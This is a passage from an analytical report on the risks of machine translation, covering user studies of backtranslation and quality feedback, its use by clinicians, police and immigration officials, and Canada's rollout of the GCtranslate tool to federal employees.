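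Flaws in the estimates explain much of this. Nine of the 28 translations posed at least a moderate clinical risk, but the software gave only two of them its lowest label. It described five as retaining most of the meaning and two as fully consistent with the original. A physician who followed these labels would have given patients dangerous instructions. The software had learned to predict overall quality, and a translation can keep most of the original meaning but lose the part that matters to the patient.

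Backtranslation may have worked partly by making the physicians more suspicious. Physicians who saw backtranslations did better than the other group on inadequate translations but worse on adequate ones. A sound Chinese sentence can come back as garbled English because it goes through the software twice, and a physician who sees the garbled English may reject the correct translation. Rejecting it would have done little harm in this experiment, because the researchers had asked participants to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. It would do more harm if the written instructions were the patient's only source of information.

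Backtranslation raised confidence in one of these experiments and apparently raised suspicion in the other. The results are compatible because people in both seem to have responded to how the backtranslations looked. The web-form translations were mostly good, so their backtranslations probably looked right. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose sentences likely to cause errors, so many of the backtranslations must have looked wrong. Backtranslation falsely reassures people only when it hides an error, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

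### When the original is hard to understand

Comparing two English texts helps only if the user understands both. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers a text beside what looked like the result of translating it into Chinese and back. The researchers had prepared this second text in advance, in two versions. ChatGPT wrote one, which was easy to read but dropped some of the content, and a researcher restored the missing content in the other. Participants saw either simple stories or passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*.

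With the simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With the *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02, yet the easy version had lost far more. On a 0-to-1 measure of vocabulary shared with the original, it scored 0.14, while the faithful version scored 0.45.

Some of these readers may have preferred a clear paraphrase to a faithful one, since they were asked about overall quality and didn't have to act on the text. Mao and colleagues also collected the ratings of the two versions at different times. Still, legal notices and insurance letters are often as hard to follow as Stoic philosophy, and people have more reason to worry about errors in them. For such texts, a question-and-answer table might work better than a plain backtranslation because it directs attention to particular facts, but this is a guess, since Ki and colleagues tested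 only short public health sentences.

### Hurried users, rarer languages and speech

Participants in these experiments had more reason to be careful than most people who use a translation app. Ki and colleagues' task took the median participant 15 minutes, and anyone who got more than 70% of the decisions right earned a bonus. Participants were also asked an explicit question about every sentence. Someone sending a message from a railway platform is asked no such question and may never look for feedback. Of the four kinds of feedback, ordinary apps readily offer only backtranslation, and the user has to think of reversing the translation.

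People in a hurry may also mistake a translation system's speed for quality. Zouhar and colleagues compared three English–Czech systems. The most accurate scored 4.33 for quality and the fastest 4.19, but people were equally confident in both. The researchers suggest the faster system's speed as one possible reason.

The results probably apply least to languages with little training data. Participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment knew almost no Spanish, but before seeing any feedback they shared 73% of the good translations and only 49% of the bad ones. They may have recognised numbers, names and words that look alike in the two languages. An English speaker looking at Amharic, which has its own script, would have far fewer of these clues. Backtranslation would also be less reliable, because the software would make mistakes in both directions and many good translations would look wrong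 when translated back. Quality estimation models also have fewer examples to learn from in rarer languages. The experiments on feedback covered Spanish, Chinese, Czech, Estonian and French, so they did not test these effects in the languages where translations are worst.

Translating speech adds another source of error, because the software may misrecognize a word before translating it. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 45 people who had different levels of French. Participants could listen to French sentences and read English translations by Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI. They chose which sentences to replace with a professional translation, and a separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned points if the answer was right, but fewer points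 the more sentences they had replaced.

One group saw highlights on the English text, which they could read. The program's answers were right 70% of the time for this group, compared with 65% for people without help. But the group had the lowest average score, 38.5 points against 46.9 without help, because people replaced almost anything highlighted. A real app could not offer highlights this good, since the software that produced them had access to a correct English text.

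Another group, which saw a transcript of the French, had the highest average score, 49.8, and people with intermediate French gained the most. Fluent speakers scored lower with the transcript than without it, perhaps because they listened less carefully. Each combination of language level and feedback had four to seven people, so these differences are only suggestive.

Practice helped people with intermediate or fluent French choose better. People with only basic French did not learn where the system failed, and replaced more and more sentences to be safe. All groups found it hardest to learn which topics the system translated badly, although Whisper did worse on passages about sport than on those about science. A developer who knew about this difference could tell users in one sentence.

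People who receive a translation remain the hardest to help. Ki and colleagues note that backtranslation would not suit them, and a table would need questions and answers in the reader's own language. Improving the translation itself may help these readers more. Ayvazyan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and then revise its translations accordingly. They report that this made the instructions considerably easier to understand and act on, but they still want a person to check the result and take responsibility for it.

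### Nobody has compared these aids with a plain disclaimer

None of these experiments included a group that saw only a general warning, such as "This translation may contain errors." Zouhar, Mehandru and Ki, each with colleagues, compared feedback with no feedback. Their results therefore show that a backtranslation or a table can be better than nothing, but not that either is better than a general warning, which any developer could easily add.

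A disclaimer might make people hold back more translations, good and bad alike, as in the invented example of a general warning. But participants in Ki and colleagues' experiment could already tell good translations from bad ones slightly better than chance, so a disclaimer might have made some of them look harder and notice a changed number or a missing name. Adding two groups to the experiment would be enough to test this, one that sees a disclaimer before the second decision and one that decides again without seeing anything new.

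## How do people use machine translation where errors are costly?

Most machine translation outside experiments carries little risk. Yao (2026) reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month. Together they translate about a trillion words, or roughly 1,000 each, and the phrase they translate most often is "Thank you". In *Machine translation in society*, Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues surveyed 1,200 UK residents and found that respondents often used machine translation for non-essential purposes.

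If one in 10,000 of the trillion words Google translates each month came from a conversation with a doctor, a police officer or an immigration official, Google alone would handle 100 million such words a month. Yao does not give the real share, so the best evidence comes from researchers who have asked professionals how they use machine translation.

### What professionals report

Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, asked 2,520 people working in British health care, social care, legal services, emergency services and policing whether they had used machine translation at work, and a third had. İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, put similar questions to 449 Finnish public employees, including 88 police officers, and 82% had used it. The table compares the machine translation users in each survey.

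| | UK, spring 2024 (829 users) | Finland, autumn 2025 (368 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Used Google Translate | 96% | 82% |
| Used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 10% | 52% |
| Used it to deal with or inform the public | 78% | 62% |
| Used it because their employer recommended it | 15% | 6% |
| Said that workplace training had mentioned it | 11% | 42% |
| Felt at least somewhat confident using it | 89% | 95% |

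Officials in the Finnish survey used machine translation more than twice as much as those in the British survey, but the surveys differed too much to show that this holds for officials in the two countries generally. Vieira recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research. İlkılıç and colleagues relied on contacts and organisations to pass on an invitation, which people who already used these tools may have been more likely to accept. Over 80% of the British sample worked in health or social care, compared with only 4% of the Finnish sample. Chatbots had also become far more popular between the two surveys, and İlkılıç and colleagues attribute much of the gap in use to this change in technology.

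The British users were less able than the Finnish users to notice mistakes. They most often needed translations between English and Polish, but only six of the 829 had Polish as their first language, and the foreign language they most commonly knew was French. Many of the Finnish users translated between Finnish, Swedish and English, which they knew at least in part. İlkılıç and colleagues also combined machine translation with knowledge of the languages. Two of the three could not read all the survey answers, so they used DeepL and Google Translate, and the third, who knew all three languages, corrected the results.

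More than half of the British users had used machine translation to talk to someone in the same room, and 58% had used their own phones or computers. An employer can put a notice on its intranet or on a work laptop but has little control over what a nurse sees on a personal phone.

Many employers have said nothing about machine translation. In the British survey, 72% of users said that no workplace training had ever covered it. Some users said their employer recommended it, but Vieira suspects that many of them were describing what their colleagues usually did. Guidance for primary care in the National Health Service (NHS) advises against using it, and some NHS trusts say their staff do not use it. A 2025 review by Félix do Carmo, cited by İlkılıç and colleagues, found the tools in wide use across the NHS, mostly without policies, risk assessments or clear accountability.

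Some employers give precise instructions. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Machine translation* allows staff at the Welsh council to use machine translation to get the gist of an email or draft an informal reply in Welsh, but forbids them to use it for letters, minutes, posters or anything else they will circulate. The notice gives little help to someone who needs to talk to a member of the public, because it restricts machine translation to internal purposes and doesn't suggest what to do when nobody present speaks the language.

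### Hospitals and patients' rights

Hospital staff often translate general leaflets in advance, but they write discharge instructions for each patient, usually at short notice. In *Multilingual Access to Critical Services in the Age of AI*, Vieira (2026) reports that in 2019 researchers at the Olive View-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles found obvious translation errors in 75% of the Spanish instructions that staff had written on the spot. Machine translation had caused most of these errors. One patient's instructions read, in Spanish, "your United States is normal" because the doctor had written "US", meaning ultrasound.

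A patient who reads this will at least know that something has gone wrong. The doctor won't, and may never hear about it.

A mental health advocate in Britain, who explained legal rights to patients detained in hospital, learned of a similar problem by chance. The advocate had used Google Translate for some written information. Vieira, in *AI Translation in Critical Services*, quotes the advocate as saying that an interpreter later called the text "almost unintelligible". A detained patient who cannot understand a statement of their rights may not know that they can challenge the detention, and is also poorly placed to complain about the translation.

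### Police searches and arrests

American courts have examined machine translation closely because police need a person's free and informed consent for some searches. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes two cases.

In September 2017 a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and questioned him through Google Translate on a laptop. The software translated the trooper's question "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which sounded more like a request to find the car, because *buscar* usually means to look for something. Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In June 2018 a federal court ruled that the consent had not been clear enough and excluded the evidence.

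When translated back into English with Google Translate, the Spanish came out as "Can I find the car?" The trooper could have run this check at the roadside in a few seconds. Backtranslation has many weaknesses, but it would have exposed this mistake.

A Pennsylvania trooper had much clearer signs that the translation was failing in December 2018. He and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone back and forth, and Google Translate left some of the driver's longer answers untranslated. It rendered one as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper continued until he had what he took to be consent to search the luggage and the car. He had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle but did not use them. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021.

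The Pennsylvania case suggests that users may not stop when a translation looks bad. Readers in Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study did lose trust in a system after one clumsy passage, but they were only rating it, while the trooper was trying to finish a search.

Police may also act on a translation that nobody involved asked for. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook automatically translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no officer who knew Arabic had checked the original. Facebook apologised for the error. A warning to readers of the translation might have made the police more careful, but warning the worker would not have protected him, because he had written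 in his own language and had no reason to think about translation.

In November 2026, police in Bhopal, India, reportedly used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian student's rape complaint into Hindi. They had just rescued her from a house after neighbours heard cries for help, and they arrested two foreign nationals. Reports did not mention an error in the translation, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026) noted that they did not mention an independent check either.

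The officers understandably wanted to know at once what she was saying. But if the translation stays in the file, a defence lawyer may compare her first complaint with her later testimony, and a difference that the software introduced could look like a change in her story. A qualified interpreter could prevent this by going through the original account with her once the emergency is over.

### Asylum claims

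In asylum cases, too, a person's credibility can depend on a translation. On 5 October 2026 a British immigration tribunal decided *AA v SOSHD*, an appeal against the refusal of a protection claim. A witness known as YR had submitted a letter in English saying that he had known the appellant in Egypt and that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. The barrister Lee (2026) quotes the key paragraphs of the judgment.

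YR first told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end that read like a chatbot offering further help, beginning "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format". When asked about this, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

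The judge called it unfortunate that it was left to the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who had filed the letter, to notice this. Since a person had been involved, the Home Office's representative did not argue that the translation should reduce the letter's weight. His objection to YR's evidence was that it went further than the appellant's own account.

Nothing in the passages Lee quotes suggests that ChatGPT mistranslated the letter. YR had also asked someone who could read both languages to compare the letter with its translation, a precaution the American troopers had not taken. The judge learned about the software only because nobody had deleted an offer it had added. A dedicated translation tool would not have added one, so the question might never have come up if YR had used such a tool. Tribunals may have received many other machine-translated letters, accurate and inaccurate,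 without knowing it.

Immigration officials have used these tools too. ProPublica reported in 2019 that an internal manual at US Citizenship and Immigration Services recommended free online translators, including Google's, to officers checking refugees' social media posts. Google said its tool was not meant to replace human translators. An officer who had read both Google's statement and the manual would probably follow the manual. The refugee would have seen neither, and might never learn that a joke or slang term had been mistranslated as something sinister.

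### Why do people carry on despite the warnings?

People most often use machine translation in high-stakes settings because no interpreter is available when they need one. A nurse in Vieira's 2024 survey wrote that professional translators "have to be booked and rarely match the times" when language barriers arise. Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians, who also described a lack of time and resources.

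Waiting for an interpreter can also do harm. Vieira's *Critical Language Barriers* includes an interview with a social worker who went with the police to arrest a parent for hitting a child. The parent spoke no English, and a telephone interpreter took 30 to 40 minutes to find. While they waited, the social worker used Google Translate to explain what was happening and to ask whether a friend or relative could look after the child. Otherwise, the parent would have spent that time not knowing why a police officer and a social worker were in the house. The book also quotes a supervisor of emergency call handlers, who described using machine translation just to tell callers that staff were trying to connect an interpreter.

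Past success also encourages people to use machine translation. In the 2024 survey, 82% of users said they would choose it again, and only 11% thought it involved more risks than benefits. But most of them couldn't read the translations. If a pharmacist's instructions come out wrong in Romanian, the customer may nod, go home and take the wrong dose, and the pharmacist will remember the conversation as a success. Because undetected mistakes look like successes, they make users a little less likely to believe later warnings.

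Few people plan to use a free app for a medical consultation. A nurse may start by using one to explain visiting hours, where a mistake would do little harm, and then a relative asks about the patient's medication. To stop using the app at that point, the nurse would have to interrupt a conversation that seems to be going well and wait for an interpreter. The Kansas stop also began with ordinary questions, and the one that needed legal precision came later.

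The person who sees the warning is often not the one a mistake would harm. The rule for deciding whether a translation is worth using weighs the benefit of a right one against the harm of a wrong one, and it assumes that both fall on the same person. But a busy doctor gets part of the benefit, in saved time, while the patient bears most of the harm. A doctor who cares about patients will still try to take that harm into account, but can easily underestimate it because it happens to someone else after the appointment.

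### Is an unreliable translation better than none?

The case for machine translation depends on what would happen without it. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported on a study that found no evidence that anyone had tested Google Translate for patient safety in live medical conversations with refugees and migrants. The researchers recommended that doctors stop using AI tools in consultations unless the tools were designed or validated for medical interpreting. This makes sense if a doctor can call an interpreter. If not, a ban leaves the doctor with unvalidated alternatives such as gestures, guesswork or a relative who speaks some English.

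Professional services can also fail. Vieira's book describes the official review of a baby's death in London in 2017, for which a court convicted the babysitter of manslaughter. A support worker had tried to text the baby's mother, who spoke Vietnamese, through Google Translate. When this didn't work, the worker decided to use an interpreter for all future visits. But a service once booked a Mandarin interpreter by mistake, and a doctor's practice asked the mother to bring a friend to an urgent appointment. The review found that the language barriers could have made the mother more vulnerable and so put her child at risk, but it did not attribute the death to translation.

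In an even worse case, reported in The Linguist, the magazine of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, a hospital patient still under the effects of an anaesthetic had a telephone interpreter "for a couple of minutes only". She begged the staff not to remove her uterus, but they went ahead with the hysterectomy. Many patients never get an ideal interpreter with plenty of time, so it would be wrong to compare machine translation with one.

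Still, the claim that there is no alternative to machine translation is sometimes an excuse. The Pennsylvania trooper had the right forms in his car. A hospital that uses the same consent form for thousands of patients can pay for one good translation and use it for years. Vieira recommends professional translation for text that is stable, reusable and not urgent, especially if it has legal force, and is more tolerant of machine translation when a worker has to act immediately. The Chartered Institute of Linguists worries that free tools will hide the need for interpreters, and wants public services to protect or increase their translation budgets. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but the worry is reasonable, because a manager who never hears about missed interpreter bookings when staff get by with their phones has little reason to pay for more interpreters.

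Accuracy also matters, and it varies greatly between languages. Slator's *Google Translate for use in medical emergencies* covers a 2021 study by Taira and colleagues, in which Google Translate kept the overall meaning of patient-specific discharge instructions 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% of the time in Armenian. By the rule above, the Spanish translations would be worth using as long as an error did less than about 16 times as much harm as a correct translation did good. For Armenian, the limit would be about 1.2 times. The app was therefore a sensible stopgap for Spanish but far less reliable for Armenian, although it carried the same general warning for both.

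Those percentages are probably too low for current systems. Google now uses its Gemini models in Translate, and translation has improved for many languages since 2021. But Yao's announcement covers almost 250 languages and gives no accuracy figure for any of them, so a nurse with an Armenian patient can't tell from it how much Armenian translation has improved.

More recent evidence comes from Wikipedia, where mistakes are usually less dangerous. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports on a study by the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that translates articles with AI. Across 119 articles and ten language pairs, its translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning. Colliander does not break the results down by language.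 A small share of serious errors is reassuring in an encyclopedia, but in a prescription a single one can endanger the patient even if the rest of the text is correct. Colliander also describes a medical translator who found that an AI had changed micrograms to milligrams, which makes a dose a thousand times too high.

### What incident reports leave out

These incidents show that serious errors happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. Three court cases a year would be alarming if police had used machine translation for 100 searches, but reassuring if they had used it for a million.

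Most failures also go unreported. The Kansas and Pennsylvania cases reached court because the searches led to criminal charges, which gave the defence a reason to have the Spanish examined. If a trooper misunderstands a driver, searches the car and finds nothing, the driver will probably just leave. The advocate's unintelligible text became known because an interpreter happened to see it. Fluent errors are the least likely to be reported and the most likely to mislead, because the text shows no sign of a mistake.

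People who collect incidents choose which ones to tell. An interpreter's list of the scariest stories is a fair source for what can go wrong, but it is unlikely to include successes. Several of the best-known stories date from 2017 and 2018, so they are also weak evidence of how often current systems would make the same mistakes.

Surveys have the opposite weakness. Vieira and İlkılıç and colleagues can estimate how many of their respondents use machine translation, but respondents could not report errors they never noticed. The researchers at Olive View avoided both problems by examining the instructions that staff had given to patients, without waiting for a complaint. A hospital or police force could do the same with a random sample of its own translations if it kept them, but it usually has no record of translations that staff make on their own phones.

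## What happened when Canada gave its public servants a translation prototype?

Canada's federal government has tried to move this kind of unrecorded use to its own tool, GCtranslate, which the Translation Bureau built for federal employees. It translates between the country's two official languages, English and French. The Bureau called it a prototype in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was the government's default tool for routine internal translation. The Bureau's one earlier attempt to give employees a translation program, in 2016, caused a political row.

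### The "language comprehension tool" of 2016

The 2016 program, Portage, came from the National Research Council of Canada. The Translation Bureau planned to open it to all federal employees on 1 April. According to Circuit's *From science fiction to reality*, the Bureau wanted it to help employees understand their second language and translate short, unofficial messages. The French-language press was hostile to the plan, which one headline called a worrying precedent. In February, members of Parliament began an inquiry because of reports about the tool and the Bureau's shrinking staff. They heard 18 witnesses over six meetings, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Official Languages' *Study on the Translation Bureau*.

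Translators objected mainly to the lack of checking. ATIO (2016), the professional association for translators and interpreters in Ontario, wrote to the minister that employees would use the software "without revision by language professionals". In response, the Bureau's chief executive, Achimov, told Slator that the software was "not meant for any material that goes out to the Canadian public".

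Achimov told the committee in March that a million federal users turned to Google Translate and similar tools every week, according to the record on openparliament.ca. She was probably counting visits, since the public service has only about 350,000 employees even now. In a pilot with 300 employees, most of the texts had been short polite messages, emails between colleagues and out-of-office replies. Each use brought up a message telling people to send official documents to a professional, with a link for doing so.

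In April a witness from the Language Technologies Research Centre described stricter conditions to the committee (also on openparliament.ca). Employees were not to load classified text, and could use the results only for their own information. A professional translator, "not a bilingual clerk", had to revise any translation before they distributed it.

By the end of May, the Bureau also made people tick a box certifying that they had read the terms of use. Under those terms, the tool was for comprehension and did not replace translation services. A Bureau official hoped that these measures would leave users "well-informed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Research on online contracts suggests that many people will have ticked the box without reading the terms.

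Officials had begun to call Portage a "language comprehension tool", and the department was still using that name when Slator asked about it later. The name was probably more useful than the box, because an employee could learn from it alone that the program was for reading. But someone who receives a translated email sees neither the name nor the box. According to openparliament.ca, a critic of the tool had suggested a remedy in April, an advisory that a machine had done the translation, so that people would not pass the translation on.

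### Why the Bureau built a new tool

Portage did not stop employees from using free websites. The Logic, a Canadian business newspaper, obtained a December 2024 Bureau presentation through an access-to-information request. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reported that demand from departments had fallen by 17% in the 2023–24 fiscal year, although the government was producing more text. The Bureau concluded that employees were getting translations elsewhere. Many used free internet tools, some of which stored government text on servers outside Canada.

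Other departments had built their own tools. The Justice Department's version, JUSTranslate, handled about 20,000 documents in its first year. Lawyers there had good reason to want one, because they cannot paste privileged documents into a public website, but the Bureau thought it was a waste of money for every department to build its own.

Zepporah Toh, who helped lead the GCtranslate project, gave a similar explanation in a talk that is now a Canada School of Public Service training video, *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026). Employees had grown impatient with waiting days or weeks for a translation. The new tool would keep their text in Canada and use Canadian government terms, because it was trained on the Bureau's own translations. The government approved it for material up to "Protected B", a level for information whose release could seriously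 harm a person or an organisation.

Both aims are reasonable, but making translation secure doesn't make it accurate. An employee who switches from Google Translate to GCtranslate no longer risks leaking a document, but may still send a colleague a mistranslated sentence.

Toh said the team started with the smallest version employees could use and "did not have the time" for all the usual steps of a government technology project, which would have taken two to three years. This is a common argument for releasing a prototype, and a fair one if the trial is small and its users know that the checks were shorter than usual.

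### What the Bureau told employees

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that includes the Bureau, opened the tool to its own staff on 10 June 2025 under the name PSPC Translate. In September the trial added five more organisations, including the federal police and the finance department. In the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), the minister announced "an AI prototype for official languages translation".

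The Translation Bureau's slides for employees, *GCtranslate*, also use the word "prototype", but only on the second slide. The title slide describes the tool as "For Reliable Translation In Official Languages". Whether employees expect the translations to be right may depend on which slide they remember.

The slide headed "Caution" is much more helpful. It begins with a general warning that all AI tools can make mistakes, then asks employees to think about what a translation error could do. Could it damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or legal proceedings, endanger health or safety, or violate the Official Languages Act, which gives English and French equal status in federal institutions? If so, employees should consider using the Bureau. The next slide lists examples:

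| AI translation is appropriate | Errors could have serious consequences |
|---|---|
| Informal emails between colleagues | Acts, regulations and orders |
| Invitations to internal meetings | Memoranda, submissions and reports to Cabinet or the Treasury Board |
| Teams messages | Strategic plans and frameworks |
| Personal notes | Everything for public release, such as speeches, web pages, safety advisories and contracts |
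| Minutes of internal meetings | |

These lists are among the clearest limits any developer has set for a translation tool. Like the limits in NLLB-200's model card, they don't require users to judge the translation. The Bureau also tells users what to do about a risky text. Through the tool, they can ask a translator to answer questions or revise the output, a service that most users of free apps don't have. At Parks Canada, this typically takes one working day, according to *Discover GCtranslate*, a notice to the agency's staff (El-Komos, 2026).

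Some documents fall between the lists, such as a letter to one person about their pension or a manager's written assessment of an employee. Staff who ask the four questions should catch both. Minutes are more doubtful, since colleagues may consult them months later to find out what was decided, and a mistranslated decision could matter a good deal. The Translation Bureau was stricter here in its earlier advice on machine translation, always recommending professional revision for anything staff would distribute, even when the tool had been trained for the purpose.

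The slides also give no error rate, so an employee can work out how much harm a mistake would do but has to guess how likely one is. The only example of an error is "bin" translated as *poubelle*. It comes from a sign that Reevely and Hemmadi describe, apparently at a security checkpoint, with instructions to put keys and phones in a bin in English and in the garbage in French. The Bureau was already using this example in 2024, before GCtranslate existed, so it shows how translation can go wrong in general rather than what this tool gets wrong.

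### From prototype to default

On 30 April 2026, the government began to extend GCtranslate beyond the trial. Three weeks later, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* directed institutions to use it as the default AI tool for routine internal translation as soon as they received it. Institutions that face serious obstacles have 90 days to inform the Secretariat.

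The same notice contains the strongest safeguard in the tool's history. It requires institutions to have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For all other translations, the Secretariat "strongly recommended" a review but did not specify who should do it.

The table shows how the conditions have changed since 2016.

| | Portage, 2016 | GCtranslate trial, 2025 | GCtranslate since May 2026 |
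|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Language comprehension tool | Prototype | Default AI translation tool |
| Main purpose | Understanding texts and short unofficial messages | Routine texts with little at stake | Routine internal translation |
| Professional review | Before any distribution, according to a witness in Parliament | Advised if an error could do harm | Required for high-impact texts |

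The conditions for internal texts have become looser, which is partly justified by how much translation software has improved since 2016. The rule for public texts is now firm, but it binds institutions, and individual employees have to be told about it. El-Komos's notice to Parks Canada staff, from the same month, only "strongly recommended" consulting the Bureau about high-visibility content or text where errors could affect safety. An employee who read only that notice would have thought the review was optional.

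Government publications gradually stopped calling the tool a prototype. On 22 May, the day after the Treasury Board notice, the Canada School of Public Service published Toh's talk with "prototype" in the title. At the end of the month, the Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* still described a prototype on trial in seven organisations "only", although Parks Canada, which was not one of them, had already announced the tool to its staff. In June the minister announced the wider release in the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), which instead called it a "secure AI-powered translation tool" that had completed "a successful pilot".

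According to that announcement, the Bureau had improved the translations since the launch, and translators assess the results. The government did not include test results or explain what the tool had to achieve before it stopped being a prototype, so employees could not tell from the change of name which faults the Bureau had fixed. A prototype label is useful mainly during a trial, when it can remind a small group of testers to look for mistakes and report them. Once an employer makes a tool the default, most of its users just have a message to send, and they will reasonably assume that somebody has checked the tool.

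The lists of documents don't have this problem, because a safety advisory needs a translator's review whether the tool is a prototype or a finished product. The Bureau can keep the lists as they are and shorten them only when it has evidence that the tool has improved.

The Secretariat evidently still considers GCtranslate unproven in some respects. The notice is temporary because the tool is "newly deployed", and the Secretariat will reassess the notice within two years. This wording is as candid as the word "prototype" was, but its most likely readers are the technology managers who have to implement the notice.

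### What employees did with it

Employees adopted GCtranslate quickly. According to the Bureau's slides, about 800 people a day used it while it was available only in the first department, and they translated a million words a day in total. The department has about 19,000 staff, so roughly one in 25 used it on a given day, for an average of 1,250 words each, or more than three pages. The average doesn't show whether a typical user translated a dozen emails or a single report.

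Toh also claimed in the training video that in three months the tool had translated four times as much as the Bureau typically handles in a year. Figures in the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* contradict this. Professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to March 2026, so four times as much would be about a billion. GCtranslate had translated about 380 million words by 30 June 2026, more than a year after its launch. Toh herself put the tool's total at 142 million at the time of the talk. She may have meant four times what the Bureau translates for her department, a much smaller amount.

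On the correct comparison, the tool still produced about one and a half times as many words in a little over a year as professionals translate in a year. But the two totals cover different kinds of work, and Toh said that much of the text the tool translated had never gone to the Bureau.

The direction of translation supports this. About 93% of the Bureau's professional work for departments is from English to French, compared with about 70% of GCtranslate's output. GCtranslate's other 30% is about 114 million words from French to English, while professionals probably translated no more than 15 million words in that direction. The department also told reporters about a "noticeable increase" in translation from French to English, according to Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*.

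There are two likely reasons for this increase. English speakers may be using the tool to read what French-speaking colleagues have written, which was the purpose of Portage. Or French speakers may be writing in French more often because they can now translate their work for everyone else, which would benefit employees who have long had to work in English. The second use is also safer, because many French speakers could check the English version themselves.

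According to the slides, user satisfaction exceeded 90%, but some of these employees may have been unable to read the translations, as many users in the British survey were. The people who receive the translations are better judges of their quality, but the slides include no satisfaction figure for them.

The Bureau's data don't include the share of translations that employees send to a translator for revision. This would be the most useful figure, because it would show whether employees act on the Bureau's advice. The data do cover the number of words translated, organisations with access and interrupted interpreting sessions in Parliament.

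There is little public information about errors either. In November 2026, the technology website MobileSyrup reported in *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) that GCtranslate had made "a ton of translating errors" in its first six months. If the six months began with the launch in June 2025, they fell entirely within the trial, when finding errors was part of the purpose. The phrase also doesn't show how often the tool fails. At a million words a day, a tool that made one mistake in every 10,000 words would still make 100 mistakes a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the mistakes are in instructions that people follow rather than in minor messages such as lunch invitations.

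### Who will be there to check?

The Bureau plans to reduce its staff while the tool spreads. Its business plan for 2025 to 2030 would remove 339 posts by not replacing people who retire or resign, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of the Bureau's workforce, which was about 1,300 in 2025. The posts include managers and administrators as well as translators, and a department spokesperson said the final number could change with demand.

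The government argues that demand for traditional translation has fallen because departments have turned to free websites and their own AI tools. The 17% drop came before GCtranslate, so the new tool cannot have caused it. If employees were going to use machine translation anyway, they are better off with a secure tool that gives them quick access to a translator. The Bureau also has to cover its costs, and the fund that finances its work for departments took in $141.6 million in 2025–26 but spent $146.3 million. And if GCtranslate handles routine messages, the remaining translators can spend their time on difficult texts.

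The translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (ACEP in French), argues that translators are not getting that time. Its vice-president for translation, Antoine Hersberger, told Reevely and Hemmadi that managers were using AI tools to push translators to work faster and at lower quality. Requests to revise machine output added to their workload. In a letter that ACEP (2025) made public, a group of translation professors had also warned that the promised efficiency would come from higher quotas and lower quality.

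The union also argues that French speakers will lose the most, because more than 90% of federal translation is from English to French and they have to read the bad translations. In October 2026, three public-service unions made their case together on Parliament Hill, alongside opposition politicians (Rebei, 2026, *« Le français en paye le prix »*). In December, Hersberger said that clients now often expect hundreds of thousands of words to be translated within a few days. The union complains that more and more AI translation goes out with no review (Vachon, 2026, *Fédéral*).

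The union has an interest in protecting jobs, and it has not published a count of unreviewed texts. Its members do see the texts that clients send for repair, but that means they mostly see the failures. Kelly Burke, the commissioner of official languages, whose job is to protect language rights, told The Canadian Press that AI can be useful for translation if a qualified professional is involved to prevent errors.

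As a rough calculation, if a tenth of the 380 million words from GCtranslate needed a professional's review, translators would have 38 million words to check, or 15% of everything that professionals translated in 2025–26. Revising is usually faster than translating from scratch, so the Bureau could probably manage this today. It would be harder with a quarter fewer staff and more departments using the tool every month. The one-day turnaround would probably slip first, and employees who have to wait a week for a revision may decide to do without it, just as they once decided not to wait for a translation.

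The government says the Bureau will adjust its plans if demand rises. But demand measures only the revision employees request, which may be much less than they need. An English-speaking manager who can't see the mistakes in a French text has no reason to order a revision. If most employees skip the optional review, the Bureau will record low demand and replace fewer of the translators who leave, even if errors are increasing. The compulsory review of high-impact texts partly protects against this because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. However, in its notice, the Secretariat asks institutions only to confirm that they have implemented this review, not to report how many texts a translator has reviewed.

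## Does a disclaimer move responsibility from the developer to the user?

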